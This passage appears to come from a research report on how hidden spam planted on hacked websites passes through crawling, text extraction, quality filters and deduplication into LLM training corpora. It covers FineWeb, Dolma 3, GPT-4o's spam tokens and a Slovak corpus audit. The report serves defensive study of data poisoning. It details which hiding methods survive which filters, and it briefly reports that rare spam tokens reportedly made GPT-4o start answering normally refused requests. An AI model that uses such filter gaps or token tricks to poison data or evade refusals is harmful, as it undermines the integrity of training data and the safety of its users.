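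The mean repair time is a poor measure of the risk if it leaves out pages that nobody repaired. Abandoned conference sites and old journal pages will contribute more spam to a corpus than their share of the attacks suggests, and sites with attentive administrators will contribute less.

The chance also grows when a corpus combines many crawls. If attackers alter a page for 75 hours in each of 12 months and a crawler visits it once a month, the chance of at least one capture is:

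1 − (1 − 75/720)¹² ≈ 73%

One capture is enough, because Common Crawl does not change its main files after writing them.

However, these calculations assume that the crawler visits the page. Common Crawl says that it generally archives only a selection of pages from each website. *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs* (Vaughan, 2026) reports 2.1 billion pages from 45.5 million hosts, an average of 46 pages per host. Well-connected domains such as universities get more, but a large university has far more pages than any one crawl will cover. If Common Crawl visits a particular page in half of its monthly crawls, the 10% chance for a single month falls to about 5%.

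The crawler also needs the page's address. If an attacker alters a long-standing page, Common Crawl may already have that address on its list. The crawler can't capture a newly created spam page until it finds a link to the page or reads the address in the site's sitemap. If the owner deletes the page within a few days, CCBot may never find it. But large spam campaigns link their pages to one another across many sites, so a crawler that finds one of them may find others.

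### What text extraction keeps

Whether spam in an archived page survives text extraction depends partly on how the attacker hid it. Zagi and colleagues found `display: none` on 51.7% of the Indonesian pages. On 22.8%, the attackers had positioned links and keywords far outside the visible area, in one case 50 million pixels to the left.

In the `display: none` examples, the instruction to hide the text is in the HTML tag itself, so an extraction tool can detect it without the site's separate style files. If an attacker puts the instruction in one of those files and the HTML contains only an innocent-looking label, a tool that reads only the HTML can't detect that the block is invisible.

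Corpus builders mostly get plain text in one of four ways. The simplest is to use Common Crawl's WET files, which contain text already extracted from the HTML. Builders who want cleaner text extract it from the HTML themselves with a tool such as jusText, Trafilatura or Resiliparse. The table shows what to expect from each option based on its general approach, not measured survival rates for hidden text. The extraction rules can also change between versions.

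| Source of text | Corpora that used it | `display: none` in the tag | Off-screen position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl's text files | C4 | Keeps the text | Keeps the text |
| jusText | Pile-CC | Ignores the styling and judges the text | Ignores the styling and judges the text |
| Trafilatura | RefinedWeb, FineWeb | Should usually remove the text | Has no specific rule for it |
| Resiliparse, set to extract main content | DCLM, Dolma 3 | Should usually remove the text | Has no specific rule for it |

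Common Crawl's text files offer the least protection against hidden text. They leave out scripts and style code but keep menus, footers and other text on the page, whether or not a browser would display it. The library page would appear as its opening hours followed by "garden chairs cheap", "garden chairs online" and "buy chairs".

The jusText program divides a page into blocks and classifies them by features such as their length, the proportion of common words like "the" and "of", and how much of the text consists of links. About 40% of the characters in the garden-chair block are link text, far more than jusText normally accepts, so it would probably discard the block whether or not it was hidden. A hidden paragraph of ordinary sentences would look like part of an article, and jusText has no rule for removing hidden text.

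Trafilatura and Resiliparse look for boilerplate and for some signs that text is hidden, so they should catch the library example, which uses `display: none`. However, Trafilatura can switch to other extraction methods when its main one finds too little text, and these may restore a block that the main one removed. Resiliparse keeps much more of the page when it runs without its main-content setting.

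Neither tool is likely to recognize an off-screen block as hidden, because that would require calculating where the browser would draw it. They might still remove a block at the very end of a page, which Kaspersky's examples included, because they may treat it as part of the footer. A block in the middle of an article would be more likely to survive.

Even a tool that removed every `display: none` block would fully clean at most 51.7% of the Indonesian pages. On the rest, the spam was off-screen, visible, hidden in some other way or present only as a redirect. The share fully cleaned would probably be lower than 51.7%, since attackers can use several methods on one page. They had also changed the page's title in 84 cases, and removing a hidden block would not restore the title.

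Graf and colleagues found that Resiliparse kept 71.9% of inserted reader comments. That figure doesn't apply to hidden spam, because comments are visible and usually consist of sentences. Blocks hidden with `display: none` should survive less often in Resiliparse and more often in Common Crawl's text files.

A corpus builder can find out whether a particular pipeline captures hidden text by creating a few harmless pages with a distinctive sentence hidden in different ways and places, then processing them with the same tool version and settings as the real crawl. The test should include text hidden through a separate style file, because the archived HTML then contains the fewest signs that the text is hidden.

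By default, these extraction tools keep a link's text, such as "garden chairs online", but drop its address, which mattered most to the spammer. They also drop the styling, so a later filter can't tell from the text alone whether a visitor could have seen it, and has to judge the page by its web address and its words.

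## Whether domain and quality filters remove it

Filters remove pages that are entirely spam much more reliably than legitimate pages with a little spam in them. URL filters mostly let through a hacked university site because they block domains with a bad reputation. Text filters usually score the whole page, so a short hidden block hardly changes the score of a long article.

### What the web address reveals

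A corpus builder can use web addresses to block bad sites, to give extra weight to trusted ones, or to decide which sites to crawl most. A hacked site with a good reputation tends to avoid being blocked, receive the extra weight, and be crawled heavily.

A blocklist names sites whose pages the corpus builder drops. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes one with 4.6 million domains, combined with a score for suspicious words in the web address. Later corpora borrowed from it, including FineWeb, an English corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from the AI company Hugging Face. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues say in *The FineWeb Datasets* that its address filter targets adult sites. Dolma 3, the training data for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models, also borrowed, using banned words from both RefinedWeb's and FineWeb's lists. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues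 report in *Olmo 3* (2025) that this step removed 2.3 billion of 252.6 billion documents, or 0.9%.

A university's domain gets onto a blocklist only if a person or software has noticed the spam. Filters that check URLs for banned words are more likely to catch pages that spammers add, since their URLs often contain search terms. These filters can't catch a hidden block of spam on an existing page, because the page's URL stays the same.

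Blocklists can also miss sites that were hacked and later cleaned. Dolma 3 draws on crawls from 2013 to 2024. If spammers hacked a site in 2015 and the owner cleaned it a month later, a blocklist from 2024 probably wouldn't include the site, but a 2015 crawl might still contain the spam.

Blocklists can catch hacked sites when security companies label domains automatically. For example, Kaspersky's software could block the law firm's and the florist's sites for customers because of their "Adult content" labels. A corpus builder who used these labels would remove the hidden spam along with the legitimate text around it. If one page in 10,000 has a hidden block, dropping the domain discards 9,999 clean pages. Blocking only the affected hostname, such as one department's site, would discard fewer clean pages. None of the corpora discussed here comes with a count of how many blocked domains were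 hacked sites, so it's unclear how often this happens.

If a builder gives trusted domains extra weight, for example by including every university page twice, any hidden spam on those pages gets the same extra weight. The main open web corpora don't seem to do this, partly because it doesn't improve the models. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced the DCLM corpus, tested PageRank as a filter. Models trained on the top 20% of pages by PageRank averaged 26.1 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 27.5 without the filter and 30.2 with a classifier that scored the text.

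OpenAI used a kind of allow-list for an earlier corpus, the GPT-2 training data, which it built from pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. Reddit users could only judge a page as it was when they voted, and a spammer might have altered it before OpenAI downloaded it.

FineWeb, DCLM and the web portion of Dolma 3 have no allow-list, but they still favor well-connected sites because they draw on Common Crawl, which uses links to decide what to copy. Dolma 3's PDF collection favors trusted sites more directly, because the Allen Institute gathered it with its own crawler, starting mainly from academic sites and paper repositories.

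| Corpus | Blocking by address | Extra weight for trusted domains | Choice of pages to crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 4.6 million domains, plus a word score | None; it blocks some common high-quality sources | Common Crawl |
| FineWeb | Adult-content blocklist | None described | Common Crawl, 96 crawls |
| DCLM | Follows RefinedWeb's rules | Tested PageRank and did not adopt it | Common Crawl |
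| Dolma 3, web pages | Banned words and parts of words | None described; weights depend on topic and text quality | Common Crawl, 104 crawls |
| Dolma 3, PDFs | None described | None described | Own crawler, with a focus on academic sites |

### How simple text rules treat two hacked pages

Suppose a university's website has two pages with casino spam, and text extraction has kept all of it. One is a casino page that spammers created, which has 100 lines of four words each, such as "slot online casino bonus", with many repeats. The other is a genuine river article, with 1,000 words in 20 paragraphs about water pollution. Spammers have added a hidden block of six short lines to it, with 30 words of casino keywords in total.

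Penedo and colleagues tested 16 possible rules for FineWeb and adopted three:

| Measure | FineWeb drops the page at | Casino page | River article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines that end in punctuation | 12% or less | 0% | 77% |
| Characters in duplicated lines | 10% or more | Most of them | 0% |
| Lines shorter than 30 characters | 67% or more | 100% | 23% |

The casino page fails every test. The river article passes them all easily, because 20 normal paragraphs outweigh six lines of spam.

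Dolma 3 has similar rules for length, symbols and repetition. It also checks individual sentences to decide whether to keep the whole page. It removes a page if at least 20% of its sentences look questionable, or if it has fewer than five sentences. If the river article has 60 sentences of its own and all six spam lines count as questionable, the questionable share is 9%, which is below the threshold.

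C4, an older corpus, would have removed the six spam lines and kept the river article, because its builders deleted every line that didn't end in punctuation. When Penedo and colleagues tried this rule for FineWeb, it deleted about 30% of all tokens. They replaced it with the 12% rule in the table, which deleted about 10%, but this meant giving up a rule that could have cut hidden keywords out of a legitimate page.

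C4 also dropped any page that contained a word from a list of obscenities, however much honest text surrounded it. A hidden block of pornographic keywords would therefore remove the entire river article, while casino keywords would probably pass because they aren't obscene. FineWeb's builders took other rules from C4 but filtered adult content by web address. Hugging Face's *FineWeb Datasheet* acknowledges that a significant number of documents with toxic or harmful content remain.

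Language filters can also miss spam on mixed pages. FineWeb and Dolma 3 keep a page if a classifier gives it an English score of at least 0.65. If the 30 hidden words in the river article were in Arabic, they would still be only 3% of the text, and the page would almost certainly count as English. A page of Indonesian gambling spam would fail this test but pass the equivalent test for an Indonesian corpus.

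### Why quality classifiers miss a short block

DCLM's builders trained their quality classifier to distinguish good text from random web pages. The good examples were instructions with answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The builders scored every page with the classifier and kept the top 10%.

DCLM's classifier uses fastText, a program that represents a text by averaging the numbers it has learned for each word. With two categories, the score before conversion to a probability is:

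score = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

Here n is the number of words and each c is one word's contribution, which is positive if the word is more typical of the good examples. (In practice, fastText can also count short phrases.) Suppose that words in the river article contribute 1 on average and casino keywords contribute −4. The casino page then scores −4, and the river article scores:

(1,000 × 1 + 30 × (−4)) / 1,030 ≈ 0.85

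The article would have scored 1 without the spam. If the cutoff were 0, spam would have to make up 20% of the words for the page to fail. With a cutoff of 0.9, the hidden block would be enough to remove the article. A short block therefore matters mainly for pages already close to the cutoff.

FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb that keeps only educational pages, was designed to accept some unrelated material. Its builders asked a language model to rate sample pages from 0 to 5, trained a smaller model on those ratings, and kept pages that scored at least 3. The rating instructions allowed a page to earn its first point even if it contained advertisements, and its third even if it included "some extraneous information". The classifier strongly favours pages about education and history, so university pages are likely to score well even though it doesn't use their web addresses.

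A high score can also cause a page's spam to be repeated in the training data. Ettinger and colleagues sorted Dolma 3's web pages into 24 topics, dropped the lowest-scoring 40% in each, and repeated the best pages up to seven times. If the river article ranked near the top of its topic, the model could train on the hidden casino keywords seven times.

But classifiers also reject a lot of good writing. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier trained in the same way as DCLM's and found that many pages it gave a 0% chance of being "high quality" were well written and informative, possibly because news-style writing is common among the ordinary web pages in its training data and rare among the good examples. A hidden block in a news article may therefore be removed only because the classifier gives news articles low scores. Just 15% of the documents in Dolma 3's original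 collection passed the rules applied before deduplication, so many hidden blocks are probably removed with their pages for reasons unrelated to spam.

Filters may miss spam written in ordinary sentences. The AI-generated articles about restaurants and eyelash salons on Nvidia's subdomain would probably pass the line and repetition rules that catch the casino page. A quality classifier might still reject them for their style and vocabulary, but it would have no information about who put them there.

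### What deduplication removes

Spammers often paste the same block into many sites, which might seem to make it easy to remove as a duplicate. But the most common method, MinHash, compares whole pages. FineWeb's version estimates how many five-word sequences two pages share, as a proportion of all the different sequences in both. If that proportion is s, the chance that it treats the pages as duplicates is:

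P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance is 77% when s is 0.75, and 98.8% when s is 0.85.

If the 30 casino words also appear in a 1,000-word article on another site, the two pages share 26 sequences out of 2,026, so s is about 0.013 and the chance of a match is practically zero. Both articles therefore stay, along with the spam in each.

MinHash would, however, almost certainly match a copy of the river article from before the hack with one from after it, because the two share about 97% of their sequences. FineWeb keeps one of them at random, so it may keep the hacked copy. It also deduplicates each crawl separately, so copies from other crawls stay in the corpus.

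Dolma 3 compares pages from different crawls and keeps the most recent copy. This removes the spam if the owner has since cleaned the page, but if the hack is recent, the hacked page replaces the clean one. Either replacement can only happen if both copies are in the same batch, because Dolma 3's builders processed the data in 32 separate batches.

More deduplication does not necessarily reduce spam. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 crawls, they kept about 10% of the text from one 2013 crawl. That 10% contained more advertisements and incoherent keyword lists than the 90% they removed, probably because good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls, while a lot of junk appears only once. Automatically generated spam pages could also survive deduplication if each is slightly different.

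Some corpora also remove repeated passages within pages, which could delete a hidden block and leave the article intact. The first version of Dolma removed duplicate paragraphs, and *Dolma* (2024) reports that this step marked 19.1% of the characters in its web text for removal. Dolma 3 removes repeated passages of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 English words) but keeps at least one copy. This could remove most copies of a long spam block that a campaign pasted unchanged into thousands of pages. The garden-chair text from the library page is only about 50 bytes, so it would normally stay.

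Dolma 3's builders also searched for these passages in more than 50 separate batches. A block on 500 pages would appear about nine times in each batch and be easy to find. A block on 20 pages might appear only once in a batch, and the software would then have nothing to match it with.

### Spam PDFs

Spam PDFs need their own filters because they are usually spam throughout, and rules for web pages don't suit documents full of tables and page numbers. PDFs make up only about 0.6% of Common Crawl, according to Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025), but they can account for much more of a training corpus because they tend to be long. Academic PDFs, for example, supply 13.6% of the tokens in Dolma 3's training mix.

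The Allen Institute's crawler collected 238 million different PDFs for this purpose. The crawler focused on academic sites, so it probably came across some spam of the kind that Stivala and colleagues found on education sites.

Before converting the PDFs with a tool called olmOCR, the Dolma 3 team dropped any file in which spam or search-optimization keywords made up more than 0.4% of the words. This check applied to files with digital text, not to scanned images. At that limit, two keywords are enough to remove a 300-word file, while a 10,000-word thesis can contain up to 40 and still pass.

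Hugging Face describes the keywords as terms related to downloads and e-books. Such terms suit a common kind of bait, in which someone searching for a free book finds a PDF full of keywords with perhaps a few real pages. A fixed list is less useful against spam on subjects it doesn't cover. For example, the "DeepNude AI" files on the Kansas attorney general's site might not have contained enough of the listed words. Filtering by the list could also remove genuine documents, such as a library's guide to borrowing e-books.

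Hugging Face considered a keyword rule for FinePDFs but expected it to remove too many good files. It instead had a large language model rate about 300,000 samples from 0 to 5, with 0 for search spam, worthless promotion or unreadable text. It then trained a smaller model to reproduce the ratings and removed English files that scored below 1, which made up 13.8% of the collection at that stage. Because the lowest rating also covered unreadable text, this figure doesn't measure how much spam there was.

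The small model scores the first 2,048 tokens of a file. If the file is longer than 10,000 characters, it also scores the last 2,048 and uses the higher score. A long file is removed only if both ends score low, and the middle isn't scored. Using the higher score keeps real reports that end with pages of references or data, but it also keeps spam files that include some real pages at one end. The filter doesn't cover languages other than English, although Hugging Face's researchers had noticed bait PDFs mostly in English.

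Downloading PDFs again may also have removed some spam by accident. Until April 2025, Common Crawl cut off files at 1 MB, so Hugging Face had to fetch many PDFs from their original addresses. It tried about 303 million and recovered 162 million. Any spam PDF that a university had deleted since the original crawl would have failed to download.

### The missing test on hacked pages

No published study appears to have run known hacked pages through these filters and counted how many pass. The results for the casino page and the river article come from applying the documented rules to some invented but plausible numbers, so they can't show what share of real hacked pages would pass.

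In the closest experiment, *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested text from people who want to disrupt AI training. The text came from two programs that trap crawlers in endless generated pages and a service that supplies deliberately faulty text and code. They ran it through rebuilt versions of the filters used for FineWeb, C4, DCLM and the code corpus StarCoder2. About 94% of the service's code passed the StarCoder2 filters, compared with 95% of ordinary GitHub code, even though a manual check found errors in two-thirds of a sample. Whether text from the crawler traps passed depended heavily on its formatting. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the filters respond to a document's format and don't check whether its content is correct.

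Pages from a crawler trap resemble the casino page, since all the text on both is junk. The river article is more like the real web pages on which Graf and colleagues altered reader comments, because the planted text made up only part of each page. The altered comments survived filtering about as often as the originals. But most hidden spam consists of keywords, and line-level rules are more likely to remove keywords than sentences.

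Researchers could test the filters directly by taking archived copies of the same page from before and after a hack and running both through one pipeline. This would show whether the spam changes the page's chance of being kept. They would also need to check the output for the spam itself, because the page can be kept whether a filter deletes the hidden block or misses it.

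## What has been found in finished corpora and model vocabularies

Several researchers have examined finished corpora and models and found web spam in them. Some of it had also appeared on a trusted website or been hosted on a trusted company's domain. Nobody has traced any of it to a break-in.

### Spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary

A language model handles text as tokens from a fixed list called its vocabulary. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with a new vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. The next day Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton University, looked up the 100 longest Chinese tokens. According to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), only three were common enough for everyday conversation. Almost all the others were gambling or pornography phrases, and the longest meant "free Japanese porn video to watch".

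Nobody at OpenAI had to pick these phrases. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and its developers usually build the list automatically from a large sample of text, using a method called byte-pair encoding:

1. The software splits the sample into chunks, for example at spaces, and splits each chunk into bytes. A Chinese character normally takes three bytes.
2. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring pieces occurs.
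3. It joins the most frequent pair into a new token and gives that token the next free number.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the list is full.

A long phrase becomes a single token only if it appears very often, word for word, in the sample used to build the vocabulary. Ordinary writers seldom repeat long phrases exactly, but spammers paste the same advertisement into thousands of pages. Spam therefore makes up a larger share of the longest tokens than of the sample itself.

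Chinese spam is also unusually likely to show up in a vocabulary, because Chinese has no spaces between words. In English, the first step of tokenization would split "free casino bonus" into three words, each of which also occurs in legitimate text. Cai thought the English tokens looked fine, but this is weak evidence that the English sample was clean, because English spam would be much less visible in a vocabulary.

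The finding was soon exaggerated. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024) quotes a follow-up article reporting that more than 90 of the 100 longest Chinese tokens were spam. The post also contains the claim that such phrases made up 90% of the language used to train the model, which a reader corrected in the comments. The first figure covers only 100 tokens in a vocabulary of 200,000 and doesn't measure how much of the training data was spam.

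MIT Technology Review found the name of a porn site in at least five GPT-4o tokens. Google had also indexed a search-results page on a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) website that listed the same porn site in Chinese. This looks like abuse of site-search pages, which doesn't require hacking the site. There is no evidence that the NIH page was in OpenAI's sample. Whoever advertised the porn site had probably put its name on many other websites, and any of them could have supplied the repetitions that led to the tokens.

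Sander Land, an engineer at the AI company Cohere, told the magazine that developers sometimes build the tokenizer from different data than they use to train the model. They tend to build it early, while filtering of the main training data can go on for months. A phrase can therefore be in the vocabulary but almost absent from the text the model learns from.

### What token numbers reveal about the amount of spam

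Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, went through GPT-4o's Chinese vocabulary systematically. Six experts and six students labelled the tokens, using Google where the meaning was unclear. "Green grass", for example, looks innocent but refers to pornographic software. As a rule of thumb, a token counted as adult or gambling content if at least three of its first five search results did. Among tokens of more than two Chinese characters, they classed 773 as polluted:

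| Category | Tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 459 | 27.7% |
| Adult content | 219 | 13.2% |
| Online video | 47 | 2.8% |
| Odd or meaningless phrases | 34 | 2.1% |
| Unofficial online games | 14 | 0.8% |
| Total | 773 | 46.6% |

The paper's abstract gives a lower figure of "more than 23%". This figure seems to include two-character tokens, since 912 of the 3,920 tokens (23.3%) in the paper's labelled data are polluted.

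The older vocabulary of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had no polluted tokens. Other companies' vocabularies had a few, but the "polluted" label is less convincing for these. The 48 in Alibaba's Qwen models include "slot machine" and "Beijing racing lottery", but also the name of iQiYi, a mainstream video service. The only one in Google's Gemma means roughly "of game". These counts came from a language model trained on the experts' labels. They are better evidence that GPT-4o was an outlier than that spam had reached every vocabulary.

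The researchers also tested whether GPT-4o could explain and repeat tokens from its own vocabulary. It correctly explained 88.0% of normal tokens but only 43.7% of polluted ones, and repeated 96.0% of normal tokens but only 54.2% of polluted ones. The high failure rate on polluted tokens fits Land's account, in which the phrases were common in the tokenizer's sample but rare in training. But the model receives each token only as a number, so it could hardly explain one that was absent from its training data. At least some of the phrases were therefore probably in that data, although the polluted group includes everyday phrases such as "watch online", which need not have come from spam.

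To estimate how much spam lay behind the tokens, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the fact that byte-pair encoding numbers its tokens roughly from most to least frequent. They built tokenizers from open corpora, where they could count the real frequencies, and fitted a curve of this form:

F(i) = a × i^b

Here F(i) is the frequency of token number i, and a and b are constants that come from the fit, with b negative. If b were −1, token 100,000 would occur half as often as token 50,000. The share of polluted text is then:

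share = Σ F(t) × S(t) over polluted tokens / Σ F(t) × S(t) over all Chinese tokens

S(t) is the length of token t in bytes, so that a long phrase counts for more than a short one.

The researchers tested the method on mC4, the multilingual counterpart of C4. It estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, while a direct count found 2.14%. The estimate was nearly 50% too high, so the method is accurate enough to distinguish 2% from 20%, but not 2% from 3%. Both figures are shares of text, so they can't be used to tell how many pages contained spam or whose pages they were.

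The paper's best-known number concerns a single token in GPT-4o's vocabulary, the name of a Japanese pornographic actress. It is token 185,946, from which the curve gives a share of 0.000085% of the text. The researchers then collected pages from Common Crawl that mention her and measured how much of their text her name takes up. The paper doesn't state that figure, but its result implies about 0.017%. Dividing one by the other gives the share of such pages in the data:

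0.000085% / 0.017% = 0.5%

As a check, Zhang, Wang and colleagues mixed pages about her into the Pile, an open corpus, at a rate of 0.5% and built a new tokenizer. Her name became token 181,497, close to its place in GPT-4o's list, and clearly higher or lower rates matched less well. This makes 0.5% plausible, but the Pile may differ a good deal from OpenAI's data, and another mixture could produce the same token number. They also describe the 0.5% in one place as a share of the Chinese data and in another as a share of the training data generally. They acknowledge that they can't verify the figure, because OpenAI hasn't published the data.

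There is more reason to doubt the paper's related claim that the actress's name appears about 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese word for "hello". The two tokens' numbers differ by less than 2%, so their frequencies estimated from the curve should be nearly equal. Most of the 2.6-fold difference seems to come from weighting by length, since her name has five characters and the greeting has two.

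OpenAI reused GPT-4o's vocabulary, built from the uncleaned sample, for o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues found the polluted tokens still in GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the documentation for its open-weight models, describes their tokenizer as an extension of GPT-4o's. Zhengyang Geng, a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, told MIT Technology Review that putting the rare spam tokens in a prompt could get GPT-4o to start answering requests it would normally refuse, before a second safety system blocked the answer.

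### An ordinary page with gambling text at both ends

One document in mC4 is the closest match in a finished corpus to a hidden spam block on a hacked page. Zhang, Wang and colleagues present it as a page from a Chinese news website, which Common Crawl copied in October 2019. Most of the text is normal, but the beginning and end are full of gambling phrases, and the name of one lottery game appears 67 times.

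The document shows that spam can reach a released corpus inside a page of otherwise ordinary text, like the casino keywords in the river article. The position of the spam is also consistent with an attack, since intruders in other cases have altered page titles and put hidden blocks at the end of pages.

But the researchers don't establish that anyone hacked the site. Its owner may have sold the space, or a spammer may have copied an honest article and surrounded it with gambling terms to attract searches. It may not have been a news site either, since the words in the page's address are Chinese for "inspirational" and "thoughts after reading", which would suit a collection of essays better than a newspaper. The site is no longer online.

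### Spam in the Slovak part of FineWeb2

A single page can't show how widespread the problem is. The best evidence of that comes from Slovak, a much smaller language than English. FineWeb2 applies the methods of FineWeb to more than a thousand languages, too many for its builders to test individually. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan, 2026) examined the Slovak part, which has 26,470,482 documents from 351,844 hosts.

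The researchers gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, read-only tools for counting, searching and sampling the documents. They asked it to find systematic faults but didn't name any. In each run it could read up to 300 documents, and it had to write a rule for every fault it found that would select the affected documents. The rules could use data already in the corpus, such as a page's web address or how many of its words are on a profanity list, so the researchers could count the matches exactly across the whole corpus.

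A native speaker then judged samples of the matches, mixed with randomly chosen documents, without seeing the addresses or knowing why each one was there. A document counted as defective if it was junk or wasn't mainly in Slovak. Leaving aside two rules for Czech text labelled as Slovak, the results were:

| What the rule selects | Share of documents | Judged defective |
|---|---|---|
| Pages on Google's free Firebase addresses | 5.32% | 14 of 19 |
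| Pages with at least three listed profanities | 0.39% | 16 of 19 |
| The same, outside Slovak and Czech web addresses | 0.36% | 10 of 12 |
| Pages with more than five listed profanities | 0.20% | 20 of 20 |
| Pages on addresses beginning with "slo." | 0.28% | 1 of 14 |
| Random documents, for comparison | – | 2 of 25 |

The three profanity rules mostly catch adult spam made of search terms and sentence fragments. Their shares can't be added, because the first rule selects every page that the other two select.

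The first row is a content farm, a mass of pages that software generates to attract search traffic. Its 1,408,437 documents are mostly incoherent strings of text scraps about money and investment. They average 1,011 words, against 438 for the corpus, so the farm supplies 12.3% of all the words. In a language with few web pages, one operation can temporarily dominate a crawl. The farm barely existed before 2022, made up 38.7% of the Slovak documents in one crawl from early 2023, and had shrunk to 0.39% by the last crawl in the corpus, from 2024.

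FineWeb2's filters were unlikely to catch the farm's pages. The language filter classified them as Slovak with an average score of 0.98. Deduplication found no large groups of matching pages because the farm combined its scraps differently each time. Šuppa and colleagues tried stricter thresholds for language identification and deduplication, and required three other language-identification programs to agree. 86.6% of the farm's pages still passed, compared with 52.0% of the other documents. These changes would have raised the farm's share of the corpus from 5.3% to about 8.6%.

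The farm's web addresses revealed it, and they also show that its operators didn't need to hack any sites. They used 2,851 subdomains of Firebase, a Google service that gives anyone a free subdomain for a website or app. Many were named after phrases such as "how to get rich" with random letters added. The operators gained the standing of a Google-owned domain by signing up. A corpus builder can't easily block the whole domain, because honest developers use it too, and the native speaker judged 5 of the 19 sampled pages acceptable.

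Some spammers imitate reputable websites instead of hacking them. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a corpus that draws partly on government websites, selected from existing web datasets by looking for government addresses. The paper reports that some spam sites had names resembling official ones. Two team members checked each domain on their list by hand, and the team added the imitators they found to blocklists. Checking who owns a domain works against imitators, but it would miss spam on a genuine government site.

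### Possible hacked sites in the Slovak corpus

The last rule in the table may have found spam on hijacked websites. It selects 73,835 documents on subdomains beginning with "slo.", which stands for Slovak. The main domains are unrelated, and one has the name of a medical college in India. The subdomains carry long articles about health and everyday life, apparently machine-translated from the same Russian originals. The model that generated the rule labeled the domains "seemingly hijacked/repurposed". Attackers may have gained control of the domains' address records, or someone may have bought the domains after their owners let them lapse. Šuppa and colleagues did not verify either explanation.

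The native speaker judged only one of 14 sampled articles defective, so the researchers kept this rule as an unconfirmed candidate. But the speaker was judging the quality of the text and couldn't see where it came from. Twelve of the 14 labels also predate the researchers' clarification that fluent text still counts as junk if the page exists only to place links or keywords. If the domains were hijacked, the articles would be planted text that reads well enough to pass both the filters and a careful human reader.

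Two smaller findings look more like text inserted into genuine pages. One is an advertising widget that appears on many unrelated hosts. The other is advertising text spliced into articles, which an extra run with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, flagged in 18,887 articles, or 0.07% of the corpus. Nobody has checked the second finding by hand, and the site owners could have agreed to the advertising in both cases. The origin of the adult spam is equally unclear. Some of it is on domains named after people or companies, and spammers could have hacked these domains, bought them after they lapsed or registered them themselves.

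### The cost of looking, and what a cheap test misses

Each of the three main runs cost between $2.21 and $2.84, and all three found the Firebase farm independently. Once the model had written the seven rules, applying them to the 26.5 million documents took 0.7 seconds and required no language model or special hardware. Classifying every document with the same model would have cost between $12,309 and $90,456, and that cost would recur with each new crawl. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the rules, because they reuse language scores and word counts that others had already computed.

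The researchers also tried an even cheaper method, in which they showed the same model 300 documents with the lowest language scores and gave it no tools for exploring the corpus. This cost $1.03 and led to four rules that the human labels supported, compared with two or three for each of the main runs. However, the main runs also measured how common each fault was. For a builder on a small budget, reading a well-chosen sample may be the better start.

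The rules catch only the patterns they describe, and the researchers don't know how much other spam remains. This gap is large for hacked sites, because a few casino keywords on a university's library page wouldn't trigger any of the rules. So the lack of a confirmed hacked page in these corpora is weak evidence that such pages are rare. Web spam does reach released corpora, in one case by the million, but the share that comes from hacked sites could be close to zero or substantial.

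A suspicious document can be traced further than anyone has traced these spam pages. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched the released FineWeb dataset for text from Nepenthes, one of the crawler traps they had tested. Common Crawl had captured 53 pages from one such trap in 2025, and one of those pages was in FineWeb. Its text was nonsense about the Red Sox and Las Vegas, but the language filter had scored it 0.985 for English. Its timestamp in FineWeb matched Common Crawl's record to the second, which ties the document to a single visit by the crawler.

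The same approach would work for the mC4 page or the "slo." articles. The matching record in Common Crawl holds the original HTML, which may show whether the spam was hidden, and an older capture may show the page without it. Neither would establish whether an intruder added the spam or the owner sold the space, so the last step would be to ask the owner.

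## How to estimate the share of injected pages that reach a corpus

Nobody has followed a confirmed hacked page into a finished corpus, so any inclusion rate for hidden spam is an estimate. The best starting point is HalfLife, a method Graf and colleagues designed for text that outsiders add to other people's web pages. Their figures for reader comments suggest that the spam on about 4% of hacked pages would reach a corpus like Dolma 3, if the crawler's copy contained it. Allowing for cloaking, repairs, hidden styling and duplicates lowers this to roughly 0.2%, though some of the numbers behind that figure are guesses.

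### The calculation for reader comments

HalfLife multiplies three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it. The text is captured if it appears in the plain text that an extraction tool produces from the crawler's copy of the page. The last factor is the chance that the page passes the corpus builder's filters. The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor covers only pages that met the earlier conditions.

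For the first factor, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for signs of comment software such as WordPress, and found them on 3.4%. For the second, they avoided posting anything on real websites. They took stored copies of pages with comments, replaced the comments with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, and ran Resiliparse on the result. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments. They then put the pages through Dolma 3's filters:

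- 28.8% passed the heuristic rules on web address, length, symbols and repetition.
- 40.4% of those passed the English-language filters.
- 47.1% of the pages still left passed the quality classifier.

The filters together therefore kept 5.5%, and the whole chain comes to 0.13%:

0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 5.5%

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

An attempt to comment on a randomly chosen crawled page would have about 1 chance in 750 of getting text into the corpus. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, which doesn't match its own stages.)

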